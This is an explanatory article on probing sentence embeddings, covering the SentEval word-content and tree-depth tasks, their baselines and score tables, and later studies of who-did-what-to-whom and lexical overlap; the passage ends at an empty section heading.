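# Probing sentence embeddings for meaning and structure: the word-content, tree-depth and top-constituent tasks

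## How sentence embeddings are probed

A sentence embedding is a single vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, that represents a whole sentence. The list might have 300 numbers, whether the sentence has five words or fifty. This lets a program easily compare two sentences by comparing their vectors, or pass a vector to a classifier that sorts reviews or questions. The model that turns a sentence into its embedding is called the encoder.

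Most encoders first produce a vector for each token (a word or a piece of one) and then combine these into a single sentence embedding, a step called pooling. Suppose three words have the two-dimensional vectors (1, 4), (3, 0) and (2, 2). Average pooling takes the mean in each dimension and gives (2, 2). Max pooling takes the largest value in each dimension and gives (3, 4). A recurrent network reads a sentence word by word and updates an internal state as it goes, so its final state alone can also serve as the sentence embedding.

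Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher (2026) write in *Know Yourself and Know Your Neighbour* that averaging is still the standard choice, but they object that it ignores syntax and token position. The objection is strongest when each word has one fixed vector, because "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" then have exactly the same average. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, each token's vector already depends on the tokens around it, so some trace of word order can survive the averaging.

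People usually judge sentence embeddings by how well they work in an application, such as detecting sentiment or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. But a good score doesn't show what information the vector contains. For example, *Probing for semantic evidence of composition by means of simple classification tasks* (Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik, 2016) notes that checking for negation words is enough to identify 86.4% of the pairs labeled "contradiction" in SICK, a dataset of sentence pairs for testing entailment. A model could do well on those pairs while having learned little beyond spotting negation. Probing replaces the application with a much simpler question about one property of the sentence.

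### The recipe

A probing experiment has four steps.

1. The researcher chooses a property with a definite answer for every sentence, such as the tense of the main verb, and collects sentences with their answers.
2. The researcher freezes the encoder, so that its weights no longer change, and runs every sentence through it. If the encoder went on learning, a good score could come from the new training.
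3. A small classifier, the probe, trains on the embeddings and the answers. Its input is the vector alone, never the sentence.
4. The researcher measures the probe's accuracy on sentences held back from training, and compares it with the accuracy of much simpler methods.

The probe is commonly either linear or a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). For an embedding *s*, a linear probe computes *Ws* + *b*, which gives each class a score equal to a weighted sum of the dimensions of *s* plus a constant. It predicts the class with the highest score. Logistic regression is a linear probe whose training converts the scores into probabilities. An MLP probe adds a hidden layer and computes *V*σ(*Ws* + *b*) + *c*, where σ is a nonlinear function such as the sigmoid, which maps each number to between 0 and 1. The hidden layer lets the probe detect a property that depends on combinations of dimensions and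 that a single weighted sum cannot represent.

Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, reasoned that if no classifier can learn to predict a property from a sentence's vector, the vector does not encode that property, or at least not in a useful way. Researchers more often rely on the positive form of this inference, that a successful probe shows the vector contains the information in readable form. Both inferences depend on the probe as well as the embedding. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2022) reviews the methodological limits that later studies found.

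### Where the method came from

Three papers from 2016 set out the approach, each probing for different information. Adi and colleagues tested for what they considered the most basic properties of any sequence: its length, the items in it and their order. They trained probes with one hidden layer on 150,000 Wikipedia sentences, with another 25,000 each for development and testing. The length probe sorted sentences into eight length bins. The word-content probe received the sentence embedding joined to one word's vector and predicted whether that word occurred in the sentence. The word-order probe received the sentence embedding and two word vectors and predicted which word came earlier.

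For the word-content task, Adi and colleagues found that if they drew absent words at random from the whole corpus, the probe tended to memorise which words were usually present and which were usually absent, instead of learning how a word related to the sentence. They therefore drew each absent word from the words that served as present ones for other sentences. For word order, they also ran a control without the sentence embedding. The remaining accuracy had to come from general patterns of English, since some words tend to precede others in any sentence.

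In *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?* (2016), Xing Shi, Inkit Padhi and Kevin Knight tested machine translation systems for grammatical properties, including tense and the sequence of main phrases in the sentence. They used logistic regression with small training sets.

Ettinger and colleagues wanted to test for meaning, in particular who does what to whom. One of their proposed tasks is to decide whether a professor is the one recommending. They advised building the negative examples from the same words as the positive ones, for example by pairing "the professor recommended the student" with "the student recommended the professor". Neither a list of words nor an average of fixed word vectors can distinguish these two sentences. Controlled sentences like these rule out shortcuts, but the text is artificial.

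### Reading a constituency tree

Two of the three tasks at issue here, tree depth and top constituents, take their answers from a constituency tree. This is a parse that divides a sentence into phrases, those phrases into smaller phrases, and so on down to the words. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\*, vector*, print the parse of a short sentence about a place in Sri Lanka. Drawn as a tree, with the level of each node on the right, it looks like this:

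```
ROOT                              1
└─ S                              2
   ├─ NP                          3
   │  └─ NNP  Dikoya              4
   ├─ VP                          3
   │  ├─ VBZ  is                  4
   │  └─ NP                       4
   │     ├─ NP                    5
   │     │  ├─ DT   a             6
   │     │  └─ NN   village       6
   │     └─ PP                    5
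   │        ├─ IN   in            6
   │        └─ NP                 6
   │           ├─ NNP  Sri        7
   │           └─ NNP  Lanka      7
   └─ .                           3
```

S stands for the sentence, NP for a noun phrase, VP for a verb phrase and PP for a prepositional phrase. The labels next to the words are parts of speech: NNP is a proper noun, VBZ a present-tense verb, DT a determiner, NN a common noun and IN a preposition.

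The depth of the tree is the length of its longest path from root to leaf. Conneau and colleagues count ROOT as level 1 and S as level 2, and in their worked example a word and its part of speech share one level. By that count, the longest path here is ROOT, S, VP, NP, PP, NP, Lanka, and the depth is 7. The top constituents are the nodes directly below S, from left to right. Here they are a noun phrase, a verb phrase and the full stop, written "NP VP ." Longer sentences can have the same top constituents because the label leaves out everything nested inside the phrases. In the slides for their conference talk, Conneau and colleagues give the same label to "The anger in his voice surprised even himself."

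### The SentEval probing suite

Conneau and colleagues built the best-known collection of probing tasks and released it with SentEval, a toolkit for evaluating sentence embeddings. They set four requirements. The only input should be one sentence embedding, which ruled out the extra word vectors that Adi and colleagues had used. Each task should allow a training set large enough for an MLP probe. The design should control for nuisance variables such as sentence length and words that give away the answer. Together, the tasks should cover a wide range of linguistic properties, though the collection is not meant to be exhaustive.

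The sentences are 5 to 28 words long and come from the Toronto Book Corpus, a large collection of text from books. The Stanford Parser, an automatic tool, supplied grammatical labels for the tasks that needed them. Each task has 100,000 sentences for training, 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing.

For the tree-depth task, the researchers sampled sentences to break the natural link between long sentences and deep trees. For the tense and number tasks, they made sure no target word appeared in both the training and test sentences, so that a probe could not succeed by memorising particular verbs or nouns. They also kept the probing sentences out of the training data of the one encoder that learned from the same book corpus. Adi and colleagues had instead tested encoders on sentences from the encoders' own training data, to measure their best performance.

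The probe is an MLP with a sigmoid hidden layer. For each task, Conneau and colleagues used the validation sentences to choose the number of hidden units (50, 100 or 200), the dropout rate (the share of units randomly switched off during training) and the strength of a penalty on large weights. For word content, which has 1,000 possible answers, they report logistic regression results instead because it did consistently better than the MLP.

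The probing tasks were applied to three kinds of sentence encoder. Two were BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read the sentence in both directions; one kept the last state and the other used max pooling. The third was a convolutional network, which builds its vectors from small windows of neighbouring words. Each kind was trained on seven objectives: translation from English into French, German or Finnish, reproducing the input sentence, writing out its parse tree, predicting the next sentence in a book, and judging whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. Comparing encoders that differ only in architecture or only in training objective separates the effects of the two.

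| Family | Task | What the probe predicts | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Sentence length | Which range the number of words falls in | 6 |
| Surface | Word content | Which one of 1,000 chosen words the sentence contains | 1,000 |
| Syntactic | Bigram shift | Whether two neighbouring words have changed places | 2 |
| Syntactic | Tree depth | The longest path from root to leaf | 8 |
| Syntactic | Top constituents | The sequence of phrases directly below S | 20 |
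| Semantic | Tense | Whether the main verb is past or present | 2 |
| Semantic | Subject number | Whether the subject of the main clause is singular or plural | 2 |
| Semantic | Object number | Whether the direct object of the main clause is singular or plural | 2 |
| Semantic | Semantic odd man out | Whether a random noun or verb has replaced the original one | 2 |
| Semantic | Coordination inversion | Whether two coordinate clauses have changed places | 2 |

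Conneau and colleagues call the boundary between syntactic and semantic tasks "somewhat arbitrary". They class the tense and number tasks as semantic, although tense and number are grammatical categories and an encoder needs structural information to tell the main clause from the others and find the tense of its verb. They call these tasks semantic because many models treat each word as an unanalysed unit. Such a model has no access to the ending "-ed" and must rely on what the sentence means, for instance that the event lies in the past.

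Conneau and colleagues class the word-content task as a test of surface information, because anyone can solve it by looking at the words, without knowing the language. Yet people often take a high score as a sign that an embedding holds meaning, since a sentence's words largely determine its topic. In an example from the slides, Helen takes a pen from her purse and writes on a napkin, and the correct answer is "wrote". A probe can get that right even if the embedding doesn't encode who wrote or what she wrote on.

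Researchers still use the suite and adapt it freely. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) trains linear probes on each layer of a language model and sorts the tasks into two groups, surface and semantic, with word content again under surface. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) translates four of the tasks, including tree depth and top constituents, into French and Chinese and recomputes the labels. It then averages the token vectors and trains an MLP probe with 128 hidden units on the frozen averages, essentially the 2016 method.

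### Baselines

Conneau and colleagues report several reference points for every task, because the same accuracy can be good or bad depending on the number of classes. An accuracy of 60% is poor with two classes but very high with a thousand, and even a very high score may have a trivial explanation.

The majority score is the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. If the classes are equal in size, it is one divided by the number of classes, which gives 50% for the two-way tasks and 5% for top constituents. Conneau and colleagues describe all their datasets as balanced, but some of their majority scores do not fit that description. Eight equal classes of tree depth would give 12.5%, but they list 17.9%. The number of depth classes is also in some doubt. They describe eight, from 5 to 12, while the loading script for a copy of the data on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models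 and datasets, lists seven, from 5 to 11. Results should be reported with the majority score for the data actually used.

The length baseline is a linear classifier whose only input is the number of words in the sentence. It shows how well length alone predicts a label.

Naive Bayes on words is a text classification method that learns from the training sentences how typical each word is of each class, then combines the evidence from all the words in a new sentence, ignoring their order. Conneau and colleagues weight the words by tf-idf, which gives more weight to words that are rare in the corpus, and they run a second version that also counts pairs of adjacent words. If this baseline does well, particular words are enough to predict the class well.

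The bag-of-vectors baseline represents a sentence as the average of its word vectors. Conneau and colleagues use published 300-dimensional fastText vectors, which are also the input to all their encoders. Unlike Naive Bayes, this baseline can draw on similarities between words, so a probe can treat a verb absent from its training data like the verbs it was trained on. The average ignores word order. An encoder that does no better than this baseline on a property has gained nothing measurable there from processing the words in sequence.

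An untrained encoder has the full architecture but random weights. Its embeddings still carry information, because its input is pretrained fastText vectors and its pooling rule and reading order affect how it combines them. Only the gap between its probing score and the trained encoder's is evidence about what training the encoder contributed.

The human bound estimates the best score one could reasonably expect on a task. Conneau and colleagues set it at 100% for the surface tasks, since a patient person could always find the answer. In bigram shift, odd man out and coordination inversion, an altered sentence may still be good English, so they asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge 1,000 sentences per task and took the majority opinion. After they discarded unreliable workers, bigram shift had 12 judgments per sentence, but the other two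 tasks each averaged fewer than three, so those two bounds are rough.

For the five tasks with automatic grammatical labels, including tree depth and top constituents, one linguistically trained author checked the parser's labels on 200 test sentences per task. The human upper bound is the share of those labels that were correct, with a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. Nobody performed the tasks, so the bound reflects errors in the labels rather than human skill, and an encoder can exceed it by learning to make the same mistakes as the parser.

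## Word content: which word does the sentence contain?

In the word-content task, a probe predicts which of 1,000 words a sentence contains, given only the sentence's embedding. Conneau and colleagues chose the words ranked 2,000 to 3,000 by frequency in their book corpus, which are mostly ordinary nouns, verbs and adjectives rather than function words such as "the" or "of". They then collected sentences that contain exactly one of these words, with the same number of sentences for each word. The 100,000 training sentences therefore include 100 for each word, and random guessing is right about 0.1% of the time.

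In the yes-or-no task of Adi and colleagues, the probe receives a sentence embedding *s* and a word vector *w*, and a random guess is right half the time. A linear probe would compute *a*·*s* + *b*·*w* + *c*, which scores the sentence and the word separately, so the result cannot depend on whether the two match. This task therefore needs a probe with a hidden layer. In the 1,000-way version, each word has its own set of weights, so logistic regression is enough.

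Conneau and colleagues objected that the extra word vector makes the score depend on two vectors instead of just the one under study. Their own version covers only a thousand words, and a high score doesn't show that the embedding also encodes the rest of the sentence.

### The scores from 2018

Naive Bayes on word counts reached 97.8%, unsurprisingly, since the answer is always one of its input words. The bag of vectors reached 91.6%.

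Algebra shows why averaging preserves words so well. If a sentence has *n* words with vectors *e*₁ to *e*ₙ, its embedding is (*e*₁ + … + *e*ₙ)/*n*. A linear probe with weights *w* for the word "purse" computes (*w*·*e*₁ + … + *w*·*e*ₙ)/*n*, with one term for each word. Training can find weights that make the term large for "purse" and small for most other words. The other terms act as noise, and longer sentences have more of them. Adi and colleagues found that accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as sentences grew longer, for both their recurrent encoders and averages.

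The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of the encoders that Conneau and colleagues tested.

| Training objective | BiLSTM, last state | BiLSTM, max pooling | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 43.8 | 88.8 | 17.1 |
| Language inference | 47.3 | 87.3 | 29.2 |
| Translation into French | 55.6 | 58.3 | 41.3 |
| Translation into German | 53.1 | 56.0 | 49.0 |
| Translation into Finnish | 52.6 | 58.3 | 51.5 |
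| Predicting the next sentence | 35.9 | 35.7 | 48.4 |
| Reproducing the input (autoencoder) | 23.3 | 17.5 | 16.8 |
| Writing the parse tree | 14.0 | 10.3 | 8.7 |

None of these encoders beat the bag of vectors. The closest was a BiLSTM with max pooling and random weights, which scored 88.8%. The same network scored 87.3% after training on language inference (judging whether one sentence entails or contradicts another). That training only preserved what the pretrained word vectors and the architecture already supplied, so the 87.3% is not evidence that language inference teaches a network to store words.

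Pooling accounts for part of the untrained score. In the same kind of network, the last state has to carry each word through every later update, whereas max pooling can take values directly from any position. But the convolutional encoder also uses max pooling, and it scored only 17.1% untrained.

Training on translation lowered the max-pooling network's score by about 30 points. Conneau and colleagues also measured the score after each epoch, or pass through the training data, and found that it kept rising. Since it still ended far below the untrained network's 88.8%, the drop must have happened during the first epoch, and later epochs recovered only some of it.

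The parse-tree encoders did worst, possibly because their target output contains phrase labels and parts of speech but no words. To produce the correct tree for a sentence containing "village", an encoder must preserve the fact that the word is a noun, but it can discard which noun it is.

### Why an autoencoder scores so low

More oddly, the autoencoder with max pooling scored 17.5%, far less than the translation encoders. An autoencoder learns to reproduce a sentence from its embedding, so the embedding ought to contain the words.

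The autoencoder learned from proceedings of the European Parliament, while the probing sentences come from books. This mismatch doesn't explain the gap, because the translation encoders learned from the same proceedings. Conneau and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder stores the words in a complex form that their probe cannot easily decode.

One possible explanation is word position. The autoencoder's decoder, which writes the sentence back out, is a two-layer recurrent network that receives the embedding at every step and builds on what it has already written. Suppose the embedding marks "purse" with one pattern when it is the third word and a quite different one when it is the seventh. A recurrent decoder can learn to use both patterns, but a logistic-regression probe has a single set of weights for "purse", so it needs the word to leave a similar trace wherever it appears. This explanation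 is a conjecture that the 2018 experiments did not test.

Adi and colleagues explained a similar puzzle differently. When they enlarged their autoencoder's embeddings from 750 to 1,000 dimensions, word-content accuracy fell, but the autoencoder's BLEU score, which measures how closely the output matches the original sentence, kept rising. They suspected that the larger decoder predicted likely words so well by itself that the encoder could pass on less. If so, some of the information really is missing from the embedding. The two explanations can both be true, though a decoder will struggle to guess words as rare as the chosen thousand from context alone.

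Either way, the score measures how easily a simple classifier can extract the word, not how much a more powerful one could recover. Although 17.5% is low by comparison, it is about 175 times the accuracy of guessing.

### Word content and performance in applications

Conneau and colleagues then compared more than 40 embeddings on the probing tasks and on applications such as sentiment classification, question classification, paraphrase detection and entailment. For each pair of probing task and application, they calculated a rank correlation, which is high when the embeddings that do well on one also do well on the other. Word content was the only probing task that correlated positively and significantly with every application. Sentence length correlated negatively with most applications.

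They concluded that, at least for the models of the time, the applications did not require particularly abstract knowledge. Other scores in the study support this. One of the applications was the Semantic Textual Similarity (STS) Benchmark, which tests how well embeddings match human ratings of similarity in meaning. The order-blind bag of vectors scored 70.2 on it, and the best of their own encoders scored 76.6. The max-pooling autoencoder scored 55.1 and the parse-tree encoder 36.1.

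The correlation is limited evidence because many of the embeddings share an architecture or a training objective, so they are not 40 independent cases. The autoencoders and parsers, which do poorly on word content and on most applications, may account for much of the pattern. An embedding can also do well on an application without a high word-content score. The max-pooling encoder trained to predict the next sentence got only 35.7% on word content but 71.5 on the STS Benchmark, slightly more than the bag of vectors.

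### Who did what to whom

The word-content task measures one ingredient of meaning, but not who did what to whom. *Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations* (Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues, 2018) examines whether embeddings capture that as well, using the kind of controlled test that Ettinger and two colleagues had proposed in 2016.

Their main task gives the probe a sentence embedding, a noun and a verb, and asks whether the noun is the verb's agent, the one who performs the action. For "the professor helped the student", the correct answer for "professor" and "help" is yes. A program generates the sentences by combining 14 nouns and verbs into active sentences, passive sentences and sentences with relative clauses, such as "the woman followed the lawyer that the student is meeting". All the nouns refer to people, and any of them could plausibly be the agent of any verb,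 so the probe can't use plausibility to identify the agent.

The researchers added several checks against shortcuts:

- The noun–verb pairs in the test sentences never appeared as pairs in training, which prevents the probe from memorising that professors tend to be helpers.
- An average of word vectors cannot record who did what, so it has to score near 50%. If it scored higher, the sentences would contain some clue that they shouldn't.
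- Random vectors in place of the sentence embeddings, or in place of the noun and verb, also had to bring the score down to chance. They did.

For comparison, Ettinger and colleagues used the same probe to test whether a given verb occurs in the sentence, whether a given noun and verb both occur, which of the two comes first, and whether a given verb is negated. Every column in the table has a 50% baseline.

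| Encoder | Agent | Negation | Word order | Two words present | One word present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | 51.3 | 50.9 | 55.0 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| Denoising autoencoder | 63.7 | 99.0 | 92.9 | 79.8 | 100.0 |
| Skip-Thought, one direction | 62.3 | 96.6 | 93.2 | 88.1 | 100.0 |
| Skip-Thought, two directions | 63.2 | 74.7 | 88.7 | 79.4 | 96.6 |
| InferSent | 50.1 | 97.2 | 86.4 | 70.1 | 100.0 |

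The denoising autoencoder learned to restore sentences from corrupted versions, and Skip-Thought learned to predict the sentences before and after a given one. InferSent is a BiLSTM with max pooling trained on language inference, the same combination that scored 87.3% on the 1,000-way task. Here it detects a single word perfectly but identifies the agent only at chance level. The other recurrent encoders do somewhat better on the agent, at 62% to 64%, but none is reliable.

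The negation scores are much higher, even though the program inserted adverbs between the negation and its verb. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the encoders simply link a negation to the next verb. This would also help explain why two-directional Skip-Thought scores only 74.7%, because half of its embedding comes from reading the sentence backwards, where the verb comes before the negation.

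These results don't prove that the agent is absent from InferSent's embeddings. The probe had one hidden layer and 4,000 training examples for embeddings of 2,400 dimensions. Ettinger and colleagues kept it simple because they reasoned that a complex classifier might reconstruct the answer from other information instead of finding it in the embedding. The same probe, with the same amount of data, did well on word order and negation. High word-presence scores are surely easier to achieve here than in ordinary text, though, because there were only 14 words to tell apart.

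### Which words drive similarity

A probe can find information that makes up only a small part of a vector. Many applications, such as search, compare whole embeddings instead, usually by cosine similarity, which is high when two vectors point in nearly the same direction. The results therefore depend on what dominates the vectors.

Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *Representation biases in sentence transformers*, studied models that start from a transformer such as BERT and are trained further to give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings. They tested two of these, MPNet and DistilRoBERTa, along with the plain average of BERT's token vectors. Their sentences follow fixed templates, such as "The [subject] [adverb] [verb] the [object]", with a small set of words for each slot. They computed the cosine similarity of every pair of sentences and fitted a linear regression that predicts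 it from what the two sentences have in common. Each coefficient shows how many standard deviations of similarity a shared feature adds.

In sentences like "The cat quickly vanishes", a shared subject added 2.26 standard deviations for MPNet, a shared verb 0.74 and a shared adverb 0.33. In sentences with an object, sharing both nouns in the same roles added 2.98, and sharing them with the roles swapped added 2.85. So "the cat chases the dog" and "the dog chases the cat" are almost as close as two sentences that agree on who is chasing whom. In sentences with three nouns ("The cat quickly sells the dog to the rat"), the number of nouns in matching positions added practically nothing once the regression accounted for the number of shared nouns.

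Plain BERT averages gave a great deal of weight to punctuation and to long modifiers such as "whose photo was in the papers". The further training greatly reduced that weight relative to the nouns, and the resulting sentence transformers emphasized the participants in the main clause. Nikolaev and Padó think this is because of the training data. It has more than a billion sentence pairs from sources such as Reddit conversations and duplicate questions, where people keep mentioning the same individuals and things but say different things about them.

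The study tested only three models, all on artificial sentences. It compared identical words with unrelated ones but not with synonyms, so its results don't show whether the models respond to the word "cat" or to the concept of a cat.

Synonyms do appear in a later experiment by Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*. They wrote 94 simple sentences and made four variants of each. For "The lawyer saved the author", the most informative are these:

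- the same event in the passive: "The author was saved by the lawyer";
- the opposite event: "The author saved the lawyer";
- the same event in near-synonyms: "The attorney rescued the writer".

In all four models that Denning and colleagues tested (BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon), the sentence describing the opposite event was closer to the original than the passive version was, but people judged the passive to be closer. The near-synonym version was the furthest from the original in the models, although people rated it as similar to the original as the passive. Denning and colleagues interpret the main result as an influence of syntax. Vocabulary may contribute, since the reversed sentence has exactly the same words as the original, while the passive adds "was" and "by".

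They also looked for the missing information by training linear classifiers to decide whether two sentences had the same agent. The sentences had 12 different structures, and each test used two structures that were absent from training. On the models' hidden layers, accuracy was mostly below 60%, with 50% as chance. In GPT-2's best layer it ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which structures the researchers held out, so the classifier had probably learned features specific to particular structures. BERT's attention heads, the components that set how strongly each word draws on the others, gave better results, with the weights of a single head reaching 79%. BERT evidently computes who did what at some point, but little of this information reaches the vector that people use as a sentence embedding.

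### Lexical influence in recent models

The problem persists in newer and larger models. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026, *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*) tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, and two specialised embedding models built on Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. Each test item has an original sentence, a paraphrase and a distractor. In one item, the original is "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building," the paraphrase is "The building contains the parked motorcycle," and the distractor is "A motorcycle is parked outside of a building." The model succeeds if the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. With random distances, that would happen a third of the time.

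The researchers applied this test to every layer. Errors were most frequent around the middle of the models and became rarer towards the end, but never disappeared. Instruction training made little difference in the first half of the layers and helped more in the second. The embedding models were nearly perfect when the distractor named a different person or place. They still struggled when only an attribute or a relation changed, such as "inside" to "outside", even though their training had aimed at similarity in meaning.

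Rizwan and colleagues also used a linear probe at each layer to identify a token from its own vector, rather than from a sentence embedding. Accuracy was high in the early layers and lowest in the middle ones. It partly recovered in later layers, then dropped again near the output. Shared words misled the similarity test most often in the middle layers, so word overlap can distort the distances between representations even when the words are hard to decode from them. One likely reason is that the middle layers also did poorly on many standard tests of meaning, so similarity in meaning would do little to bring the paraphrase closer. The researchers note that such probes show what can be recovered but do not establish a cause.

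The distortion also affects practical tools. For each of 500 news articles, Rizwan and colleagues had a language model write a decoy that reuses the article's words but is about something else. BERTScore, a metric that rates summaries by comparing token vectors, scored the decoy at least as high as the real summary in 64% of cases. BARTScore, which uses the probability that a language model assigns to the text, did so in 20%. They also used AlphaEdit to change 2,000 facts stored in Llama 3. Afterwards, the model's top prediction had changed for 56.6% of unrelated prompts worded like an edited one, compared with 49.3% of unrelated prompts with different wording.

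## Tree depth: how deeply is the sentence nested?

In the tree-depth task, a probe predicts the length of the longest path from root to leaf in a sentence's constituency tree. Conneau and colleagues treat each depth from 5 to 12 as a separate class, so for a sentence of depth 9, a guess of 8 is scored the same as a guess of 5.

Their example sentence has 22 tokens, counting punctuation, but a depth of only 5. It opens with "But right now, for the time being", lists the speaker's past, fears and thoughts as its subject, and ends with "were my business". The marked path runs from ROOT (level 1) to S (2), the verb phrase "were my business" (3), the noun phrase "my business" (4) and the word "business" (5). The opening phrases and the list add many words without increasing the depth, because they stand side by side. The earlier example, "Dikoya is a village in Sri Lanka.", has only 8 tokens but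 a depth of 7, because most of its phrases are nested inside one another.

Conneau and colleagues don't expect untrained people to be aware of tree depth. They argue that anyone who parses a sentence correctly must compute something similar, and they cite suggestive evidence that the brain tracks it.

### Length as a shortcut

Those two sentences are unusual, because longer sentences generally have deeper trees. Embeddings also encode length quite well. A probe can sort sentences into six length bins with 66.6% accuracy from the bag of vectors alone. So a probe could predict depth from length on a random sample of sentences, without using any information about structure.

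Sentence length and tree depth can be very strongly correlated. *Correction as Annotation* (2026), which describes a parser for medieval Latin, reports correlations from 0.68 to 0.85 across six Latin corpora. At the top of that range, length accounts for 72% of the variance in depth. These figures are for dependency trees rather than constituency trees, but length is confounded with depth in both.

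Conneau and colleagues broke the link between sentence length and tree depth through what they call structured sampling, which they don't describe further. One way to do this would be to give every depth class the same mix of sentence lengths. On their data, the length baseline scored 18.1%, while always guessing the most common class scored 17.9%. With 10,000 test sentences, a gap of 0.2 points could be due to chance.

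Even so, length can still help a probe when combined with other information. For example, if an embedding encodes the share of a sentence's words that are verbs, multiplying that share by the length gives the number of verbs, and more verbs usually mean more clauses and deeper nesting. Balanced sampling doesn't rule this out.

### What the 2018 encoders scored

Naive Bayes on word counts reached 24.1% accuracy, and the bag of vectors reached 37.1%. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of the encoders that Conneau and colleagues tested. The first three score columns use the MLP probe, and the last uses logistic regression.

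| Training objective | BiLSTM, last state | BiLSTM, max pooling | Convolutional network | BiLSTM, max pooling, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 28.5 | 46.2 | 30.3 | 43.1 |
| Language inference | 32.7 | 41.6 | 43.2 | 38.5 |
| Translation into French | 42.4 | 51.7 | 44.6 | 45.7 |
| Translation into German | 42.1 | 52.3 | 50.5 | 46.9 |
| Translation into Finnish | 40.8 | 50.9 | 49.6 | 45.8 |
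| Predicting the next sentence | 33.5 | 44.6 | 45.7 | 42.7 |
| Reproducing the input (autoencoder) | 35.6 | 45.5 | 46.3 | 42.3 |
| Writing the parse tree | 59.6 | 63.8 | 62.0 | 54.6 |

The untrained BiLSTM with max pooling beat the bag of vectors by 9 points, although both start from the same word vectors. Conneau and colleagues note that a random recurrent network still mixes in information about word position, which an average of word vectors lacks. Training on language inference, next-sentence prediction or reproducing the input didn't improve on the random weights, and training on translation added only about 5 points. In the other two architectures, the untrained encoders scored around 30% and translation added 12 to 20 points, so the benefit of training depended heavily on the architecture.

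The target language made little difference for the max-pooling encoder, even though Finnish is much more distant from English than French or German are. The tree-depth score levelled off early in training, while translation quality kept improving.

The best score, 63.8%, came from the encoder that learned to write out parse trees. Its training trees came from the same parser that supplied the labels, so Conneau and colleagues think its high scores on the grammatical tasks are probably an artifact. It exceeded the human bound on most of those tasks, but on tree depth it stayed 20 points below the bound of 84%. It was not an especially good parser, with 53.7% accuracy on its training task. A single misplaced phrase can also change a sentence's depth by lengthening or shortening the longest path. Conneau and colleagues similarly suggest that tree depth is harder than top constituents because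 it requires information down to the deepest leaf.

### What a bag of vectors can use

The bag of vectors ignores word order, yet it scored 13 points higher than Naive Bayes. Conneau and colleagues conjecture that word vectors carry abstract features, such as part of speech, that are related to the sentence's structure. The likely cues to tree depth are verbs, prepositions and conjunctions such as "because", since each tends to introduce a new phrase or clause. The 2018 experiments did not test which cues mattered.

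The gap between the linear and MLP probes may come from the same cues. For the encoder trained on English–French translation, logistic regression reached 45.7% and the MLP 51.7%. This 6-point gain was the encoder's largest on any of the ten tasks. Conneau and colleagues say that the tasks with the largest gains arguably require the most nuanced linguistic knowledge.

But the hidden layer also raised the bag of vectors' score from 32.3% to 37.1%, even though an average of fixed word vectors contains no record of how the words combine. A simpler explanation is that the hidden layer helps the probe count verbs, which requires multiplying their share of the words by the sentence length, a product that a weighted sum cannot approximate. The gain from an MLP is therefore weak evidence that an embedding stores the tree in some complex form.

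### A different grammar gives a different depth

Tree depth depends on the theory of grammar used to parse the sentence. Krasnowska-Kieraś and Wróblewska (2019), in *Empirical Linguistic Study of Sentence Embeddings*, rebuilt the task for English and Polish with dependency trees. These trees have no phrase nodes, and each word except the main one is attached directly to another word, called its head. The trees follow Universal Dependencies, an annotation scheme designed to work across languages, which attaches function words such as "with" to the content words they accompany.

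Their example is "She has starred with many leading actors." The root is "starred", "actors" depends on "starred", and "with", "many" and "leading" depend on "actors". The longest path from the root has three words, so the depth is 3. Using Conneau and colleagues' counting method, a constituency tree of the same sentence has a depth of 7: ROOT, S, two nested verb phrases, a prepositional phrase, a noun phrase and a word.

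Which of two sentences is deeper can depend on which of the two grammars is used. In Universal Dependencies, the root of the Dikoya sentence is "village", "Lanka" depends on "village", and "in" depends on "Lanka", so the depth is 3. The 22-token sentence, which Conneau and colleagues chose as an example of a shallow sentence, has a depth of 4. Its root is "business", and its subject "past" depends on "business". The later items of the list, including "fears", depend on "past", and "my" depends on "fears".

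Krasnowska-Kieraś and Wróblewska took their sentences from a Polish–English parallel corpus and trained their probes on 75,000 in each language. They again separated depth from length, and they used the MLP probe from SentEval. The table compares some of their scores, in percent, with those for a 750-word version of the word-content task.

| Embedding | Depth, English | Depth, Polish | Word content, English |
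|---|---|---|---|
| Average of fastText vectors | 33.0 | 30.1 | 46.7 |
| Average of BERT vectors | 38.2 | 37.8 | 45.5 |
| LASER | 39.5 | 40.0 | 59.8 |
| Average of parser vectors (COMBO) | 51.9 | 47.4 | 11.1 |

LASER is a recurrent encoder trained on translations among 93 languages. COMBO is a dependency parser, and Krasnowska-Kieraś and Wróblewska averaged its internal word vectors. They describe its advantage as "a kind of information leak" because essentially the same parser had produced the labels. The other four embeddings ranked in the same order in English and Polish, with LASER first. Krasnowska-Kieraś and Wróblewska don't report a majority score for depth, so their percentages can't be compared directly with those from 2018.

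A similar leak is possible when an encoder receives a parse as part of its input. The encoder Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher describe, for instance, needs a valid parse tree to build its sentence embedding. They left out bigram shift and semantic odd man out because half the sentences in those tasks are not fluent, which can disrupt parsing. They kept tree depth, a task the parse itself helps to solve.

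### Replacing words with synonyms

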